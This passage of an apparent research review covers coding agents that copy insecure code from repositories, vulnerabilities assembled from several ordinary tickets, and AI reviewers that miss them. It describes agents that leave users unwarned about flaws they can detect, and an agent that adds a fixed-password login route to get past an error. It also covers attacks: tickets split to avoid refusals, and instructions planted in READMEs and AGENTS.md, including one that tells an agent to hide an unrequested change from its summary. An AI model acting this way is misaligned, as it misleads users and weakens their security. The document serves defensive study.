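The other setting starts from CyberGym, a collection of known memory-safety flaws in real projects, each with a proof-of-concept exploit. Sun and colleagues kept the cases where the developers' fix touched one function and similar code existed elsewhere in the project, then reviewed about 50 of them by hand and selected 20. For each case, they removed the code around the flaw and described what that code does without mentioning the danger. They then made two versions of the project, one where the similar code elsewhere contained the relevant safeguard and one where it didn't.

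Such edits could have changed whether the program crashes, regardless of what the agent writes. To rule this out, the team put the old vulnerable code and then the developers' fix into both versions. In both, the exploit worked against the old code and failed against the fix.

One case comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code had to build the storage path for a new file on a card by adding two bytes to the path of its parent folder. The driver for another card, MyEID, contains almost the same routine, which in the secure version first checks that the path has room for two more bytes. GPT-5.6-Sol searched the project, found the MyEID routine and copied it in both versions. When the MyEID routine included the check, the new code did too and survived the exploit. Without the check, the program crashed. In the secure run, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote that it was applying the block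 "verbatim", so it apparently got the check by copying, as it did the flaw.

GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each made 100 attempts per version. All five had a lower joint rate in the insecure version than in the secure one, by 25 to 49 points and by 35.4 points on average. GPT-5.6-Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. Some of the agents may have known these public projects from training, but their rates still fell. GPT-5.6-Sol also tried to fetch the original source in half of its runs, but failed because it had no network access.

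The joint measure is less demanding here than in the web setting because its functional test checks only that the project builds. Code that compiles but does the wrong thing can therefore count as a success, which makes the 91% a poor measure of code quality. The gap is less affected because the same lenient test applies to both versions. The narrow sample is a more serious limit, since 16 of the 20 tasks come from three projects (FFmpeg, Ghostscript and OpenSC).

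### Why the gaps are 3.4 and 35.4 points

Part of the difference arises because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 3.4 points compare insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the 35.4 points compare insecure code with secure code. The comparable figure for the web services, insecure against secure neighbours, is 7.8 points, or 12.5 for GPT-5.6-Sol. The C and C++ tasks have no version without similar code, because removing it would break the project, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from bad examples and how much is help from good ones.

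A gap of 35.4 is still more than four times 7.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how much the agent depends on existing code. An agent can write a web service from its specification without opening another folder, but it cannot fill in missing code in OpenSC without learning how OpenSC stores paths. When it reads the existing code to find out, the nearest example strongly influences what it writes.

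Two features of the design probably add to this. First, a web service has to pass every functional test and resist every exploit, so copying insecure code does not change the result of an attempt that already fails for another reason, whereas a single known flaw decides the result in the C and C++ tasks. Second, the team kept only cases with a close match elsewhere in the project. In OpenSC, one block matched so closely that it could fill the hole unchanged. An automated text comparison found similar code for 253 of the 804 single-function flaws in the pool, so the larger gap applies to a situation that is common in big projects but far from universal, where an agent writes something the project already does elsewhere.

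### Telling the agent to follow the style, or to be careful

Developers often want new code to match the old code, so the team added an instruction to explore how the repository organises its code and follow the same structure and style. In the C and C++ projects, this widened the gap for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. GPT-5.6-Sol again had the largest gap. Among the web services, GLM-5.3's loss from insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbours helped all three agents more than before. The instruction is good in a well-kept project but risky in a neglected one, and developers may not know which kind they have.

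A warning to be careful with existing code and avoid bringing in its bugs had the opposite effect, narrowing the gap for every agent in the C and C++ tasks. In the web services, Claude Opus 5 did as well beside insecure neighbours as with none, GLM-5.3 recovered partly, and GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than with no instruction. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the instruction to follow the style. It apparently made agents rely less on both secure and insecure code, when it would be more useful for them to distinguish between the two.

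A general reminder to follow security best practices raised the joint rate in both versions of the C and C++ projects. With the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 100% in the secure version, so it could write all 20 pieces of code safely. It reached only 68% in the insecure version, where the surrounding examples were bad. With either kind of caution, a gap of 11 to 32 points remained between the two versions across all five agents.

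### Flaws the agent can find but does not report

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the agents could recognize the flaws in their own code. They took vulnerable code that three agents had written in the insecure projects and continued each conversation in two separate ways. In one, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. A review counted only if it named the exact flaw, and an explanation counted only if it cited another place in the project with a similar flaw. Two models acting as judges also read the final messages the agents had sent on finishing the task, before anyone had asked about bugs. The figures are percentages of vulnerable implementations.

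| Model | Found the flaw when asked to review | Cited similar flawed code as the reason | Warned the user unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8 | 78.8 | 0 |

On average, the three agents found the flaw in 69.9% of reviews. They warned about it unprompted in 0 to 11.8% of cases, with GPT-5.6-Sol at 0% and Claude Opus 5 at 5.9%. A user who reads only the closing message will therefore rarely learn that the new code is vulnerable.

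The team describes this as a mismatch between what agents know and what they do. Another explanation is that the agents may never have examined the working routines they reused from the same project, since nobody had asked them to look for bugs. The numbers fit both explanations equally well. Either way, a separate review step looks worthwhile, but the experiment does not show how well it would work. The team asked the agents only about code already known to be vulnerable, so it did not measure false alarms on safe code. It also did not test whether the agents would repair the flaw correctly.

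The explanations are weaker evidence than the reviews, because an agent's account of its choice afterwards may be plausible but not match what led to the code. The main evidence here is the paired design, which shows the influence of the existing code without relying on the agent's explanation.

### A missing check for images of zero width

Replacing secure code with insecure code both removes a safeguard and adds a bad example. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. It succeeds the A.S.E benchmark of Lian and colleagues and introduces CASE-Bench, which has 145 tasks from 144 CVEs in 51 projects and seven languages. Each task has a gap in the code, typically about ten lines long, along with functional tests and a working exploit. The benchmark uses the exploit to test whether the code is secure, and a static analyser often disagreed with the result. Security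 experts also marked the code elsewhere in each project that enforces the relevant rule, and any that breaks it.

Most of the experiments test a model on its own rather than an agent. The model receives a file with lines missing, a description of them, and a selection of other code from the project, and it writes the missing lines in a single response. This lets the researchers control exactly what the model sees.

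One example is CVE-2021-20205, a flaw in the image library libjpeg-turbo. The library's GIF reader did not reject images with zero width or height, although its readers for other formats do, and a later division by zero crashed the program. The task asks the model to read the dimensions of a GIF without mentioning that they could be zero.

GPT-5.4 attempted this with five different selections of code. Four of them lacked the zero check, and with those, GPT-5.4's code passed the functional tests but crashed on a zero-width GIF in every run. The fifth included the reader for the Targa format, which has the check. GPT-5.4 reproduced it, and its code was secure in every run. The method that made the fifth selection looks for code similar to the code around the gap, and it found the Targa reader because image readers tend to look alike. If an image reader without the check had been more similar,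 the same method would have supplied an insecure example.

### Removing one safeguard, adding one bad example

Yu and colleagues tested 13 ways of choosing the extra code on six models. Eleven of these aim only at making the new code work. Compared with showing the model only the file with the gap, they changed the functional rate by −4.8 to +8.2 points and the joint rate by −1.1 to +3.7 points. None of the changes in the joint rate was statistically significant. Filling the prompt with as much of the project as would fit, about 118,000 tokens (fragments of words), raised the functional rate by 4.0 points and lowered the joint rate by 0.5 points. A selection of about 2,700 tokens, containing the safeguards and the path an attacker's input takes through the program, raised the joint rate from 12.6% to 24.8%.

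The researchers then edited that short selection one element at a time, using three of the models. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

| Change to the code the model sees | Joint rate | Code that works but is exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the project's safe version of a function | −8.1 | |
| Remove the code that validates input | −6.7 | |
| Remove the code that states the rule | −5.2 | |
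| Remove what the calling code has to guarantee | −3.9 | |
| Insert one insecure example and keep the safeguard | | +6.3 |
| Insert unrelated code of the same length instead | | +0.6 |

Part of the 3.9 to 8.1 point drop from removing a safeguard comes from code that no longer works, because a safe function also shows the model how to do the job. Of the attempts that stopped being secure, 56% to 62% still worked but were exploitable, and the rest no longer worked. When the researchers replaced the safeguard with unrelated code of the same length, the joint rate fell by almost as much, so length did not cause the drop.

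The insertion is closer to what an agent encounters in a real repository, where secure and insecure examples appear together. On the 74 tasks whose projects contained a real insecure example, adding that example produced 6.3 points more exploitable code, even though the model could still see the safeguard. Some of the increase may come from attempts that would otherwise have failed the functional tests, since an insecure example can still show a model how to make a feature work. Those attempts still ended as working code with a vulnerability, which is the kind of code users accept.

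The 6.3-point drop is far smaller than the 35.4-point drop in the C and C++ experiment, but that experiment replaced the safeguard as well as supplying bad examples. The starting rates also differed. Even with the ideal selection, the six models in Yu and colleagues' main comparison wrote secure code in only about a quarter of their attempts, so their rate could not have fallen by 35 points, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol in the ETH Zurich study started from 91%.

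Larger selections of code include more insecure examples. With the method that found the Targa reader, the joint rate rose from 13.5% to 16.6% as the limit grew to 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% at 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of selections that included an insecure example rose from 41% to 90%. Placing the safeguard in the middle of the selection, rather than in a better position, lowered the joint rate by 5.9 points at 64,000 tokens but only 0.6 points at 4,000. Giving the safeguard a neutral name lowered it by 3.1 points, which suggests that models rely partly on a safeguard's name to recognise it.

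This kind of copying predates coding agents. Pearce and colleagues found that secure or vulnerable example functions changed how secure Copilot's suggestions were. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a newer kind of editor suggestion, which proposes the programmer's next change, sometimes in another file. They placed unsafe database code in the record of recent edits and asked for a suggestion in a file that used the safe form. Zeta, the open model in the Zed editor, proposed the unsafe form in 33 of 100 trials. When the project's test code handled file paths unsafely, Zeta did the same in production code in all 100 trials. Each experiment ran ten scenarios ten times without a matched secure version, so the rates include mistakes that Zeta would have made anyway. Zeta chose weak encryption in 90% of trials even when there was no insecure example.

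### What agents read before they edit

Unlike a model that receives a fixed selection of code, an agent can look for the safeguard. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the same 145 tasks to agents, which could explore and run the whole project but edit only the gap. All figures are percentages, and those for insecure examples cover only the 74 tasks that had one.

| Agent | Functional | Joint | Runs that saw the safeguard | Runs that saw an insecure example |
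|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.0 | 18.4 | 36 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent | 69.7 | 16.6 | 29 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 in SWE-agent | 71.0 | 16.1 | 27 | 43 |

The agents read 16 to 26 times as much code as an 8,000-token selection holds, which mostly helped them write code that works. Compared with the same models using the best of the simpler methods, their functional rates were 2.7 to 7.1 points higher, but their joint rates stayed within 1.3 points.

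Their searches help explain this. 71% of the queries named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. A project's permission rules are often in a central module that has little in common with the feature being built. An agent that searches for "amendment" or "GIF" will first find other amendment pages or image code, whether or not that code is safe.

Agents produced secure code in 34.5% of runs in which they saw the safeguard and used it, and in 12.7% of runs in which they never saw it. Agents that saw the safeguard did not use it in 41% of runs, and only 15.8% of those runs produced secure code. Agents that saw an insecure example wrote exploitable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for those that did not. These comparisons are observational, and the runs in which agents found the safeguard may have been easier. However, the removal and insertion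 experiments, in which the researchers controlled what the model saw, showed effects in the same direction.

All three agents use models that are now several generations old. No one has repeated the analysis of what agents read with newer models like GPT-6 Astra, which might search differently. The ETH Zurich results show that current agents still follow bad examples when they find them, but not how often they miss a safeguard that exists in the repository.

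### A permission that only another page mentions

The hardest cases involve rules specific to the project. In OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record through one of the pages before the fix for CVE-2022-2732. The task is to write that page's request handler, and the description does not specify who may amend records.

The correct permission check is in a different file from the gap. The page that displays a patient's details checks a permission named for amendments before it shows the amendments panel. An agent or model that looks in more obvious places will be misled. The pages that list and print amendments have no check, and the one in the file with the gap is for another permission and only affects how the form looks.

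Six models made three attempts each with every selection of code, so each selection has 18 attempts:

- With only the file itself, none of the 18 was secure.
- With the methods that aim at working code, at most three were. These tended to retrieve the unchecked sibling pages. Even the method that found the right page ranked it after them.
- With general security advice from outside the project, one was. Other attempts checked only that the user was logged in, which the attacker is, or demanded administrator rights and locked out the clinician who was supposed to have access.
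- With a method that traces the request from its form to the database, and so picks up the checks on the way, six were.
- With the code that the experts had marked, 12 were. Four of the other attempts checked the right permission, but only after the page had already carried out the request.

The outside advice failed because the missing information was specific to this project. General security knowledge doesn't include which permission OpenEMR uses for amendments. Even a stronger model has to find the right page and recognise it as the rule, which limits what it can do by itself. Across CASE-Bench, removing the code that contains the rule lowered scores by 11.3 points on access-control tasks, compared with 5.2 points overall. Some code with a correct local check was still exploitable because it relied on an unchecked value from another file that the developers had not yet fixed.

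### From one edit to years of edits

All of these experiments stop after a single contribution. Sun and colleagues worry that once a project accepts a vulnerable function, the next agent will treat it as an example, so the least careful contributor may set the standard for the most capable ones. They leave this concern to future work because their experiments cannot test it.

GPT-5.6-Sol's results allow a rough estimate of how such a cycle might run, assuming they hold for every new function in a project. The model's new functions are insecure 9% of the time when all the similar code is secure, and 58% of the time when all of it is insecure. If the risk rises in a straight line between the two, and a share *p* of the similar functions is insecure, the next function will be insecure with probability 0.09 + 0.49*p*. With no repairs, the share of insecure functions would drift towards the point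 where this probability equals *p*, which is about 18%, or double the rate when all the similar code is secure. The number of insecure functions would still grow with the project. In a project that started above 18%, the share would fall.

The 18% is not a forecast, because the straight line is a guess and copying was especially easy in the 20 tasks. The 9% and 58% also include code that did not build, which no project would accept. The calculation does show that copying alone need not cause a runaway decline, because agents also copy good code. The outcome depends on factors that one-step tests leave out, especially how quickly people find and fix the bad examples and how many new ones get past review. It would also change if agents tended to copy the first search result, because one insecure file that often came up first could then influence far more new code than its share of the project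 suggests.

Insecure code can stay available to copy for a long time. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that vulnerabilities in open-source software typically go 218 weeks, just over four years, before they are disclosed. That figure predates coding agents, and GitHub warned that its method probably overstates the delay, because security notices often list every earlier version as affected without anyone having checked them.

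*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked 302,600 AI-written commits (recorded changes) in 6,299 public projects. The researchers ran static analysers before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version of the code. Nearly 90% of all the problems they counted were untidy code with no direct security effect, so the survival rate is little evidence of how many vulnerabilities persist. The commits introduced about 1.5 security warnings for every one they removed. These warnings are not proven exploits, and the researchers did not check whether later code copied the surviving problems.

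Other work lets a model build on its own output, which is closer to how a project grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models, each in its maker's own harness, extend their own programs through 196 stages of changing requirements. The concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions rose in 77% of the runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-maintained projects. Duplicated code nearly doubled during a run. Prompts that asked for cleaner code improved quality at the start, but in most cases it then declined at a similar rate. The benchmark does not test security, but duplicating a block of code also duplicates any flaw in it.

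Two studies measured security as a model repeatedly edited the same piece of code, but without a surrounding project and with models that are now old. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that vulnerabilities built up over ten rounds, faster in the later ones. When the prompts focused on security, 27% of rounds brought a net improvement, mostly among the first three. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) ran 96 chains of repeated edits with GPT-4o and reported that security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompts asked for hardening. Finding out whether flaws spread from one part of a large project to another over years, while people and agents also repair them, would take a study that follows the same repositories through many separate contributions.

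## Vulnerabilities spread over several files or changes

An importer without a path check is flawed by itself, and a reviewer can find the flaw in one file. Other vulnerabilities exist only in the combination of several changes. For example, an agent might handle three requests for the same web application over a few weeks:

- Add a profile field that accepts data of any kind, so that different features can store their settings in it.
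- Add an endpoint (an address that receives requests from a browser or another program) that merges whatever a user sends into that user's own field.
- Show the staff tools to anyone whose profile field marks them as staff.

Each request is reasonable on its own. Flexible fields are common, users can normally edit their own profiles, and an application has to record somewhere who works for the company. But once all three changes are in place, any user can get the staff tools by sending the right entry, because the endpoint lets users edit a field that the staff page relies on as if only the application could set it. If the staff page had been added before the endpoint, the result would have been the same, but the endpoint would have looked like the mistake.

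### What a check of one change or one file misses

Many projects run automatic checks on each change before accepting it. In the example, the new field receives no outside input, the endpoint doesn't give access to anything valuable, and the staff page only reads a profile. A tool that checks each change separately never examines the attacker's input and the target together.

*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) contains 15 vulnerabilities from Python projects, each introduced over two or more commits that individually looked like ordinary work. The time between the first and last of these commits ranged from 21 days to more than three and a half years, with a median of 58 days. When the static analysers Semgrep and Bandit scanned each commit separately, they gave a relevant warning for two of the 15 vulnerabilities. One of those warnings was about a password-like key in the code, not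 the main problem, which was that more than 200 endpoints had no permission check.

Scanning the whole project as it stood just before the fix raised the count only to four, so splitting a vulnerability over several commits is only part of the difficulty. These tools look for dangerous code, and a missing check leaves them nothing to match. The sample does not show how common such vulnerabilities are, because Majumdar kept only cases whose individual commits looked harmless. Majumdar alone judged which commits looked harmless.

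Reviewing a single file can miss a vulnerability when a safeguard appears to be in place. *DREA* (2026), which proposes a vulnerability detector for whole repositories, describes a case from invenio-drafts-resources, a package that manages draft records (CVE-2021-43781). The function that publishes a draft calls the permission check without specifying which draft the user wants to publish. The check therefore tests only whether the user may publish drafts in general, and the default rule, defined elsewhere, allows everyone to do so. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have to read that rule or notice that the functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts do pass the draft to the check.

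Code can also be exploitable when its own check is correct, if it relies on an unchecked value from another file. This happened in CASE-Bench, where a model fills a gap in existing code. In 51 of the 145 tasks, the developers' fix also changed other files, which stay in their vulnerable state while the model fills the gap. Yu and colleagues found that 14% of the working but exploitable code for these tasks failed this way. All 145 tasks could still be solved securely without changing anything outside the gap. A reviewer who had not seen the fix wrote a secure version for 143 of them, and the developers' own code for the gap was enough for the other two.

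### Three ordinary tickets

An attacker could also arrange such a sequence on purpose. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measured how often coding agents complete one. Its attacker can write tickets for a development team, for instance as a malicious employee or through a product manager's stolen account. The tickets never mention a harmful aim, and the team running the agent is honest. This attacker falls between an outsider who hides instructions in a file and a user who openly asks for malware.

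The benchmark has 199 sequences of three tickets for 10 web applications, covering five programming languages and 31 weakness classes. Steinberg and Gal developed about 400 candidates with the help of language models. They kept a sequence only if each ticket read like normal engineering work and a scripted exploit failed after one or two tickets but succeeded after all three. They dropped candidates most often because the exploit did not work reliably.

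One sequence resembles the profile example. Its tickets cover a flexible field on the user record, an endpoint that merges the user's data into that field, and a bug that stops the updates from being saved. The standard one-line fix also saves the attacker's entries to the database. The exploit counts as successful once those entries are saved, although no code trusts them yet. So for this kind of weakness, which accounts for 17 of the 199 sequences, "exploitable" means that a later feature could let an attacker use the stored data to break in.

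Each agent received the tickets one at a time, each in a fresh session, so it could see the code from earlier tickets but had no memory of writing it. Excluding attempts that broke the build, the share of sequences that ended with an exploitable application ranged across the nine agents from 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 85.9% for GPT-5.3 in Codex. The five agents from Google, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, all running in the OpenCode harness, were between 65.1% and 70.4%. The agents refused twice across all these runs, both times on the same sequence.

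Every sequence has a known route to an exploitable result, so these percentages are not estimates for ordinary tickets. The paper dates from September 2026, but its models are older than those in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The agents could still sometimes avoid the flaw. Given the same tickets, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with a secure application in 93 of 199 sequences, compared with 28 for GPT-5.3.

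### Asking directly, and remembering the earlier tickets

To test whether splitting the work matters, Steinberg and Gal combined the three tickets into a single request and gave it to four of the agents. They also reran the tickets in one continuous session, so that the agent had the whole conversation in its context.

| Model | Exploitable after three tickets (%) | Change with full memory (points) | Exploitable after one direct request (%) |
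|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (Codex) | 85.9 | −22.6 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 61.8 | −2.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 58.8 | −15.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 53.3 | −10.4 | 1.9 |

The Claude models refused 78% to 89% of the direct requests, and the GPT models mostly wrote a safe version of the feature, but splitting the work avoided both responses.

The size of that effect is uncertain because the direct request may have differed in more than length. Steinberg and Gal describe it as an ordinary ticket that names no weakness, but the model refusals they print cite an explicit request for a vulnerability. If the combined wording made the purpose obvious, some of the gap comes from the wording rather than the split. The direct test also seems to have covered fewer sequences. None of the three non-zero rates is possible with 199 attempts, but all of them match 54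 attempts, with 1, 5 and 11 successes.

The memory test checks whether agents complete these sequences because they have forgotten the earlier tickets. Steinberg and Gal write that full memory closes about half the gap between the tickets and the direct request, but their published figures for these four agents imply less, from 4% of the gap for GPT-5.4 to 35% for GPT-5.3. Forgetting cannot be the only cause, because the four agents still produced an exploitable application in roughly 43% to 63% of sequences when all three tickets were in the conversation.

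The test does not identify the remaining cause. Agents may judge each request as it arrives and rarely check what the application now allows. Another possibility is that some tickets specify the risky design so closely that an agent would have to depart from them to avoid the flaw.

### Reviewing the combined change

A second agent could review the code before the project accepts it. Steinberg and Gal gave ten reviewer configurations the combined change from all three tickets, with the usual instructions for a senior engineer. On average, the reviewers approved 24.8% of the vulnerable changes. Gemini 3 Flash approved the fewest, at 9.5%, and Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode approved the most, at 38.2%. When the reviewers could also search the whole codebase, the average fell to 16.4%.

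Another brief told the reviewer to act as a penetration tester and try to write an exploit. The five reviewers that received it approved between 3.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 17.6% (GPT-5.4) of the vulnerable changes. GPT-5.4 approved fewer, 13.1%, with the ordinary brief and the whole codebase. The small open model Gemma-4-E4B-it approved 11.6% with the penetration-tester brief, compared with 59.8% with the ordinary brief and 70.9% when it could search the codebase.

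A reviewer that rejected everything would approve no vulnerable changes, so these rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Steinberg and Gal report false alarms only for Gemma with the security brief. It rejected 28 of 608 changes (4.6%) that eight popular open-source projects had accepted. The rate ranged from zero in two projects to 12% in another. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that Gemini 3 Flash's low approval rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject changes.

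Two features of the test probably inflated the reviewers' results. The reviewers saw all three changes at once, while a team that reviews each ticket when it is finished would see them separately, possibly weeks apart. Under the ordinary brief, any rejection also counted as catching the vulnerability, so a reviewer that disliked the code's style could be credited with a catch.

No one tested the security brief against an attacker who adapts to it. Steinberg and Gal chose their sequences with ordinary reviewers in mind. A ticket author who knew about the stricter brief could keep rewriting the tickets until the reviewer approved the result.

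*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used newer reviewers and a stricter standard. Its benchmark contains 265 real changes from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and nearly all of the changes introduced a vulnerability by accident. A reviewer gets the change and the full repository, and earns credit only if another model judges that it explained the actual cause.

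Wasmtime is software that runs programs in an isolated environment. A change to it switched a function from one scheme for numbering tables to another, but a caller still used the old scheme. The change looks consistent on its own, and a reviewer can see the fault only by reading the caller.

The eight models found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the vulnerabilities, and all eight missed the same 23. Overall, the models found about seven in ten vulnerabilities whose cause was in a single file, but fewer than four in ten of those whose cause involved five or more files. The difference remained among changes of similar size. The models rarely failed to open the right file. In 68% of the misses, they reported a different problem in a file that contained the vulnerability, so fixing the reported problem would have left the vulnerability in place.

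Specialised security software did not help consistently. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost. The study did not measure false alarms, so the harness may also give developers more of them to check.

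### Repeated edits without an attacker

Vulnerabilities can also accumulate when every request is honest. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 public web applications that Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable had written almost entirely. They traced each one through the project's change history and comments:

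- 110 came from a protection that the agent added in one place but not in others that needed it. In one application, new endpoints required a key, while 11 older ones stayed open.
- 100 came from repairs that weakened a security control. One agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.
- 50 came from temporary code that nobody finished. One login page accepted any password because the agent had left the check for later.

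These are people's interpretations of the project records, and they cannot show that a more careful first version would have avoided any particular flaw. They do show that an edit-by-edit check has to track new protections, because someone has to go back through the old code when one is added.

In controlled experiments, models also do worse when a task is spread over several requests, though much of the decline is in whether the code works rather than whether it is secure. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, rewrote 792 coding tasks as conversations of three requests that lead to the same final program. GPT-5 in Codex wrote working and secure code for 50.1% of the tasks when it received a single request, but for 29.0% when the three requests added functionality step by step. The longer text did not cause the drop,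 since o4-mini did slightly better when unrelated requests came before the real one than with the real request alone.

For GPT-5 in Codex, the share of all tasks that ended in working but vulnerable code barely changed, from 15.1% to 15.9%. The share that ended in working, secure code fell, mostly because more programs failed to work. Among working programs, the vulnerable share rose from 23% to 35%. The security tests ran only after the last request, so the results do not show when a flaw was introduced. Most of the programs also fit in one file.

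*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, the source of the GPT-4o results on repeated edits, also reports results for three other models over ten rounds on 24 small modules. Serious static-analysis warnings increased in 4.2% of runs with DeepSeek-V3, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.5% with GPT-5-Nano. The analyser missed some edits that deleted defences. In one run, the user asked for simpler code and the model removed the function that validated user input. The database queries were still in their safe form, so the analyser reported nothing.

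The researchers then rejected every edit by GPT-5-Nano that triggered a new warning. This removed the visible increase in warnings, but a reviewing model found hidden security losses in 20.8% of runs, compared with 12.5% without the rule. If each setting had 96 runs, as in the main experiment, the difference is eight runs, which is thin evidence that the rule does harm. The results better support the conclusion that code can pass every scan while losing its defences.

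Repeated repair can also improve security. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large repaired configuration files for cloud services over up to five rounds. The scanner Checkov listed the remaining problems after each round. The share of security checks that passed rose from 73% to about 83%.

In 13.8% of the runs, at least one check that had passed later failed. This figure includes checks that were already failing for another part of the same configuration. Counting only checks that passed everywhere and then failed everywhere lowers it to 3.3%, but excludes cases where only one of two storage areas lost its encryption. Checkov both supplied the feedback and measured the result, so neither figure includes lost defences for which it has no rule.

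## Instructions planted in repository files

In the cases so far, the harm was in the code the agent wrote. Repository poisoning can also make the agent take harmful actions, such as sending a password to an outside server, deleting data or running a script, while it works on an honest user's request. The poisoned content can arrive through a pull request (a proposed change to the project) that the owners accept, a stolen account or a package the project depends on. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction.

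Researchers have planted blunt orders, harmful steps that look like part of a setup guide, text that imitates a message from the harness, code in test or build files, and coding advice that discourages security checks.

### Why an agent can take a file for an instruction

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists five ways content from a project folder enters the same prompt as the user's request. The agent opens the README to learn about the project. The harness automatically loads a rules file, such as AGENTS.md, which holds the project's standing instructions for agents. Skill files supply ready-made prompts for particular jobs. Comments enter with the surrounding source code, and the output of tests and other commands enters after each tool call.

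Coding agents are designed to follow rules files, so an attacker who can write one can steer the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious package wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex was setting up a project. The file contained instructions to add an unrequested delay to the user's program and leave the delay out of the summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised package, which can already run code. That is reasonable for this case, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can only contribute documentation.

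Ordinary files are a problem because of how models judge where a text comes from. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues at Capital One, 2026) cites a finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models go by a text's style and position, not by the markers meant to separate one speaker from another. A model can therefore mistake a sentence in a README for an order from the system's operator if it sounds like one.

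Day and colleagues wrapped an order in an imitation of the markers that open a system message. The software running the model treated the imitation as ordinary text, so it had no technical privilege. When the order was at the end of a README, the model obeyed it in 20% of the sessions in which the model opened the file, compared with 2% for the plain wording. At the start of the file, the imitation made no real difference (6% against 8%).

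People may never see the planted text. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that GitHub does not display HTML comments, while an agent that receives the raw file reads them. People can also miss instructions in visible text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a study in which 15 people each reviewed three README files and flagged anything unusual. None identified the planted instructions, which looked like normal setup steps. The reviewers might have done better if they had known to look for an attack.

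### Reach and compliance

Planted instructions work only if the agent opens the file and follows them. In August 2026, Day and colleagues measured these two steps separately, calling them reachability and compliance. They collected 100 open-source projects in ten languages and added an instruction to the start of each README to run a harmless script that printed two markers. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI running in the OpenCode harness, to explain what each project does. An attack counted as successful if the markers appeared in the output of a command the agent ran, so no judge had to interpret the result.

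The team had a model score each project's modularity from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more interacting parts. No project scored above 7. The last three columns are percentages.

| Modularity score | Sessions | Opened the README | Ran the script after opening it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 373 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 44.0 |
| 3–4 | 450 | 90.1 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| 5–7 | 438 | 86.0 | 30.6 | 26.5 |

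The agent opened the README almost every time, so most of the difference comes from how often it followed the order there. Because the order was always in the README, the results don't fit Day and colleagues' explanation that agents treat an order inside one of many small modules as code. They also recommend modular code as a defence, but they compared existing projects and did not restructure any. The parts of the score that measure how a project divides its code and tests did not predict the ASR, while heavy use of configuration files did. The ASR also ranged from 22% for Java projects to 50% for Ruby. Something about the simpler projects made the agent more likely to follow the order, but there is little reason to think that reorganising a project would protect it.

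Whether the agent opened the file mattered more when the planted instruction was in a source file. On a subset of ten projects, the attack success rate (ASR) was 38% for files two folders deep, 24% at three and 8.5% at four, mostly because the agent opened deeper files less often. At four folders deep, the agent was also less likely to follow the instruction after opening the file.

Success rates varied between experiments, even on the same ten projects. An order in the README succeeded in 25.7% of sessions in one experiment, but compliance never exceeded 20% in the test of positions within the file. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more reliable than any single rate. The team committed the planted files to each project's history because the agent's status command would otherwise have listed them as new, and even a small clue like that could affect the results.

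### Running the tests and fixing a bug

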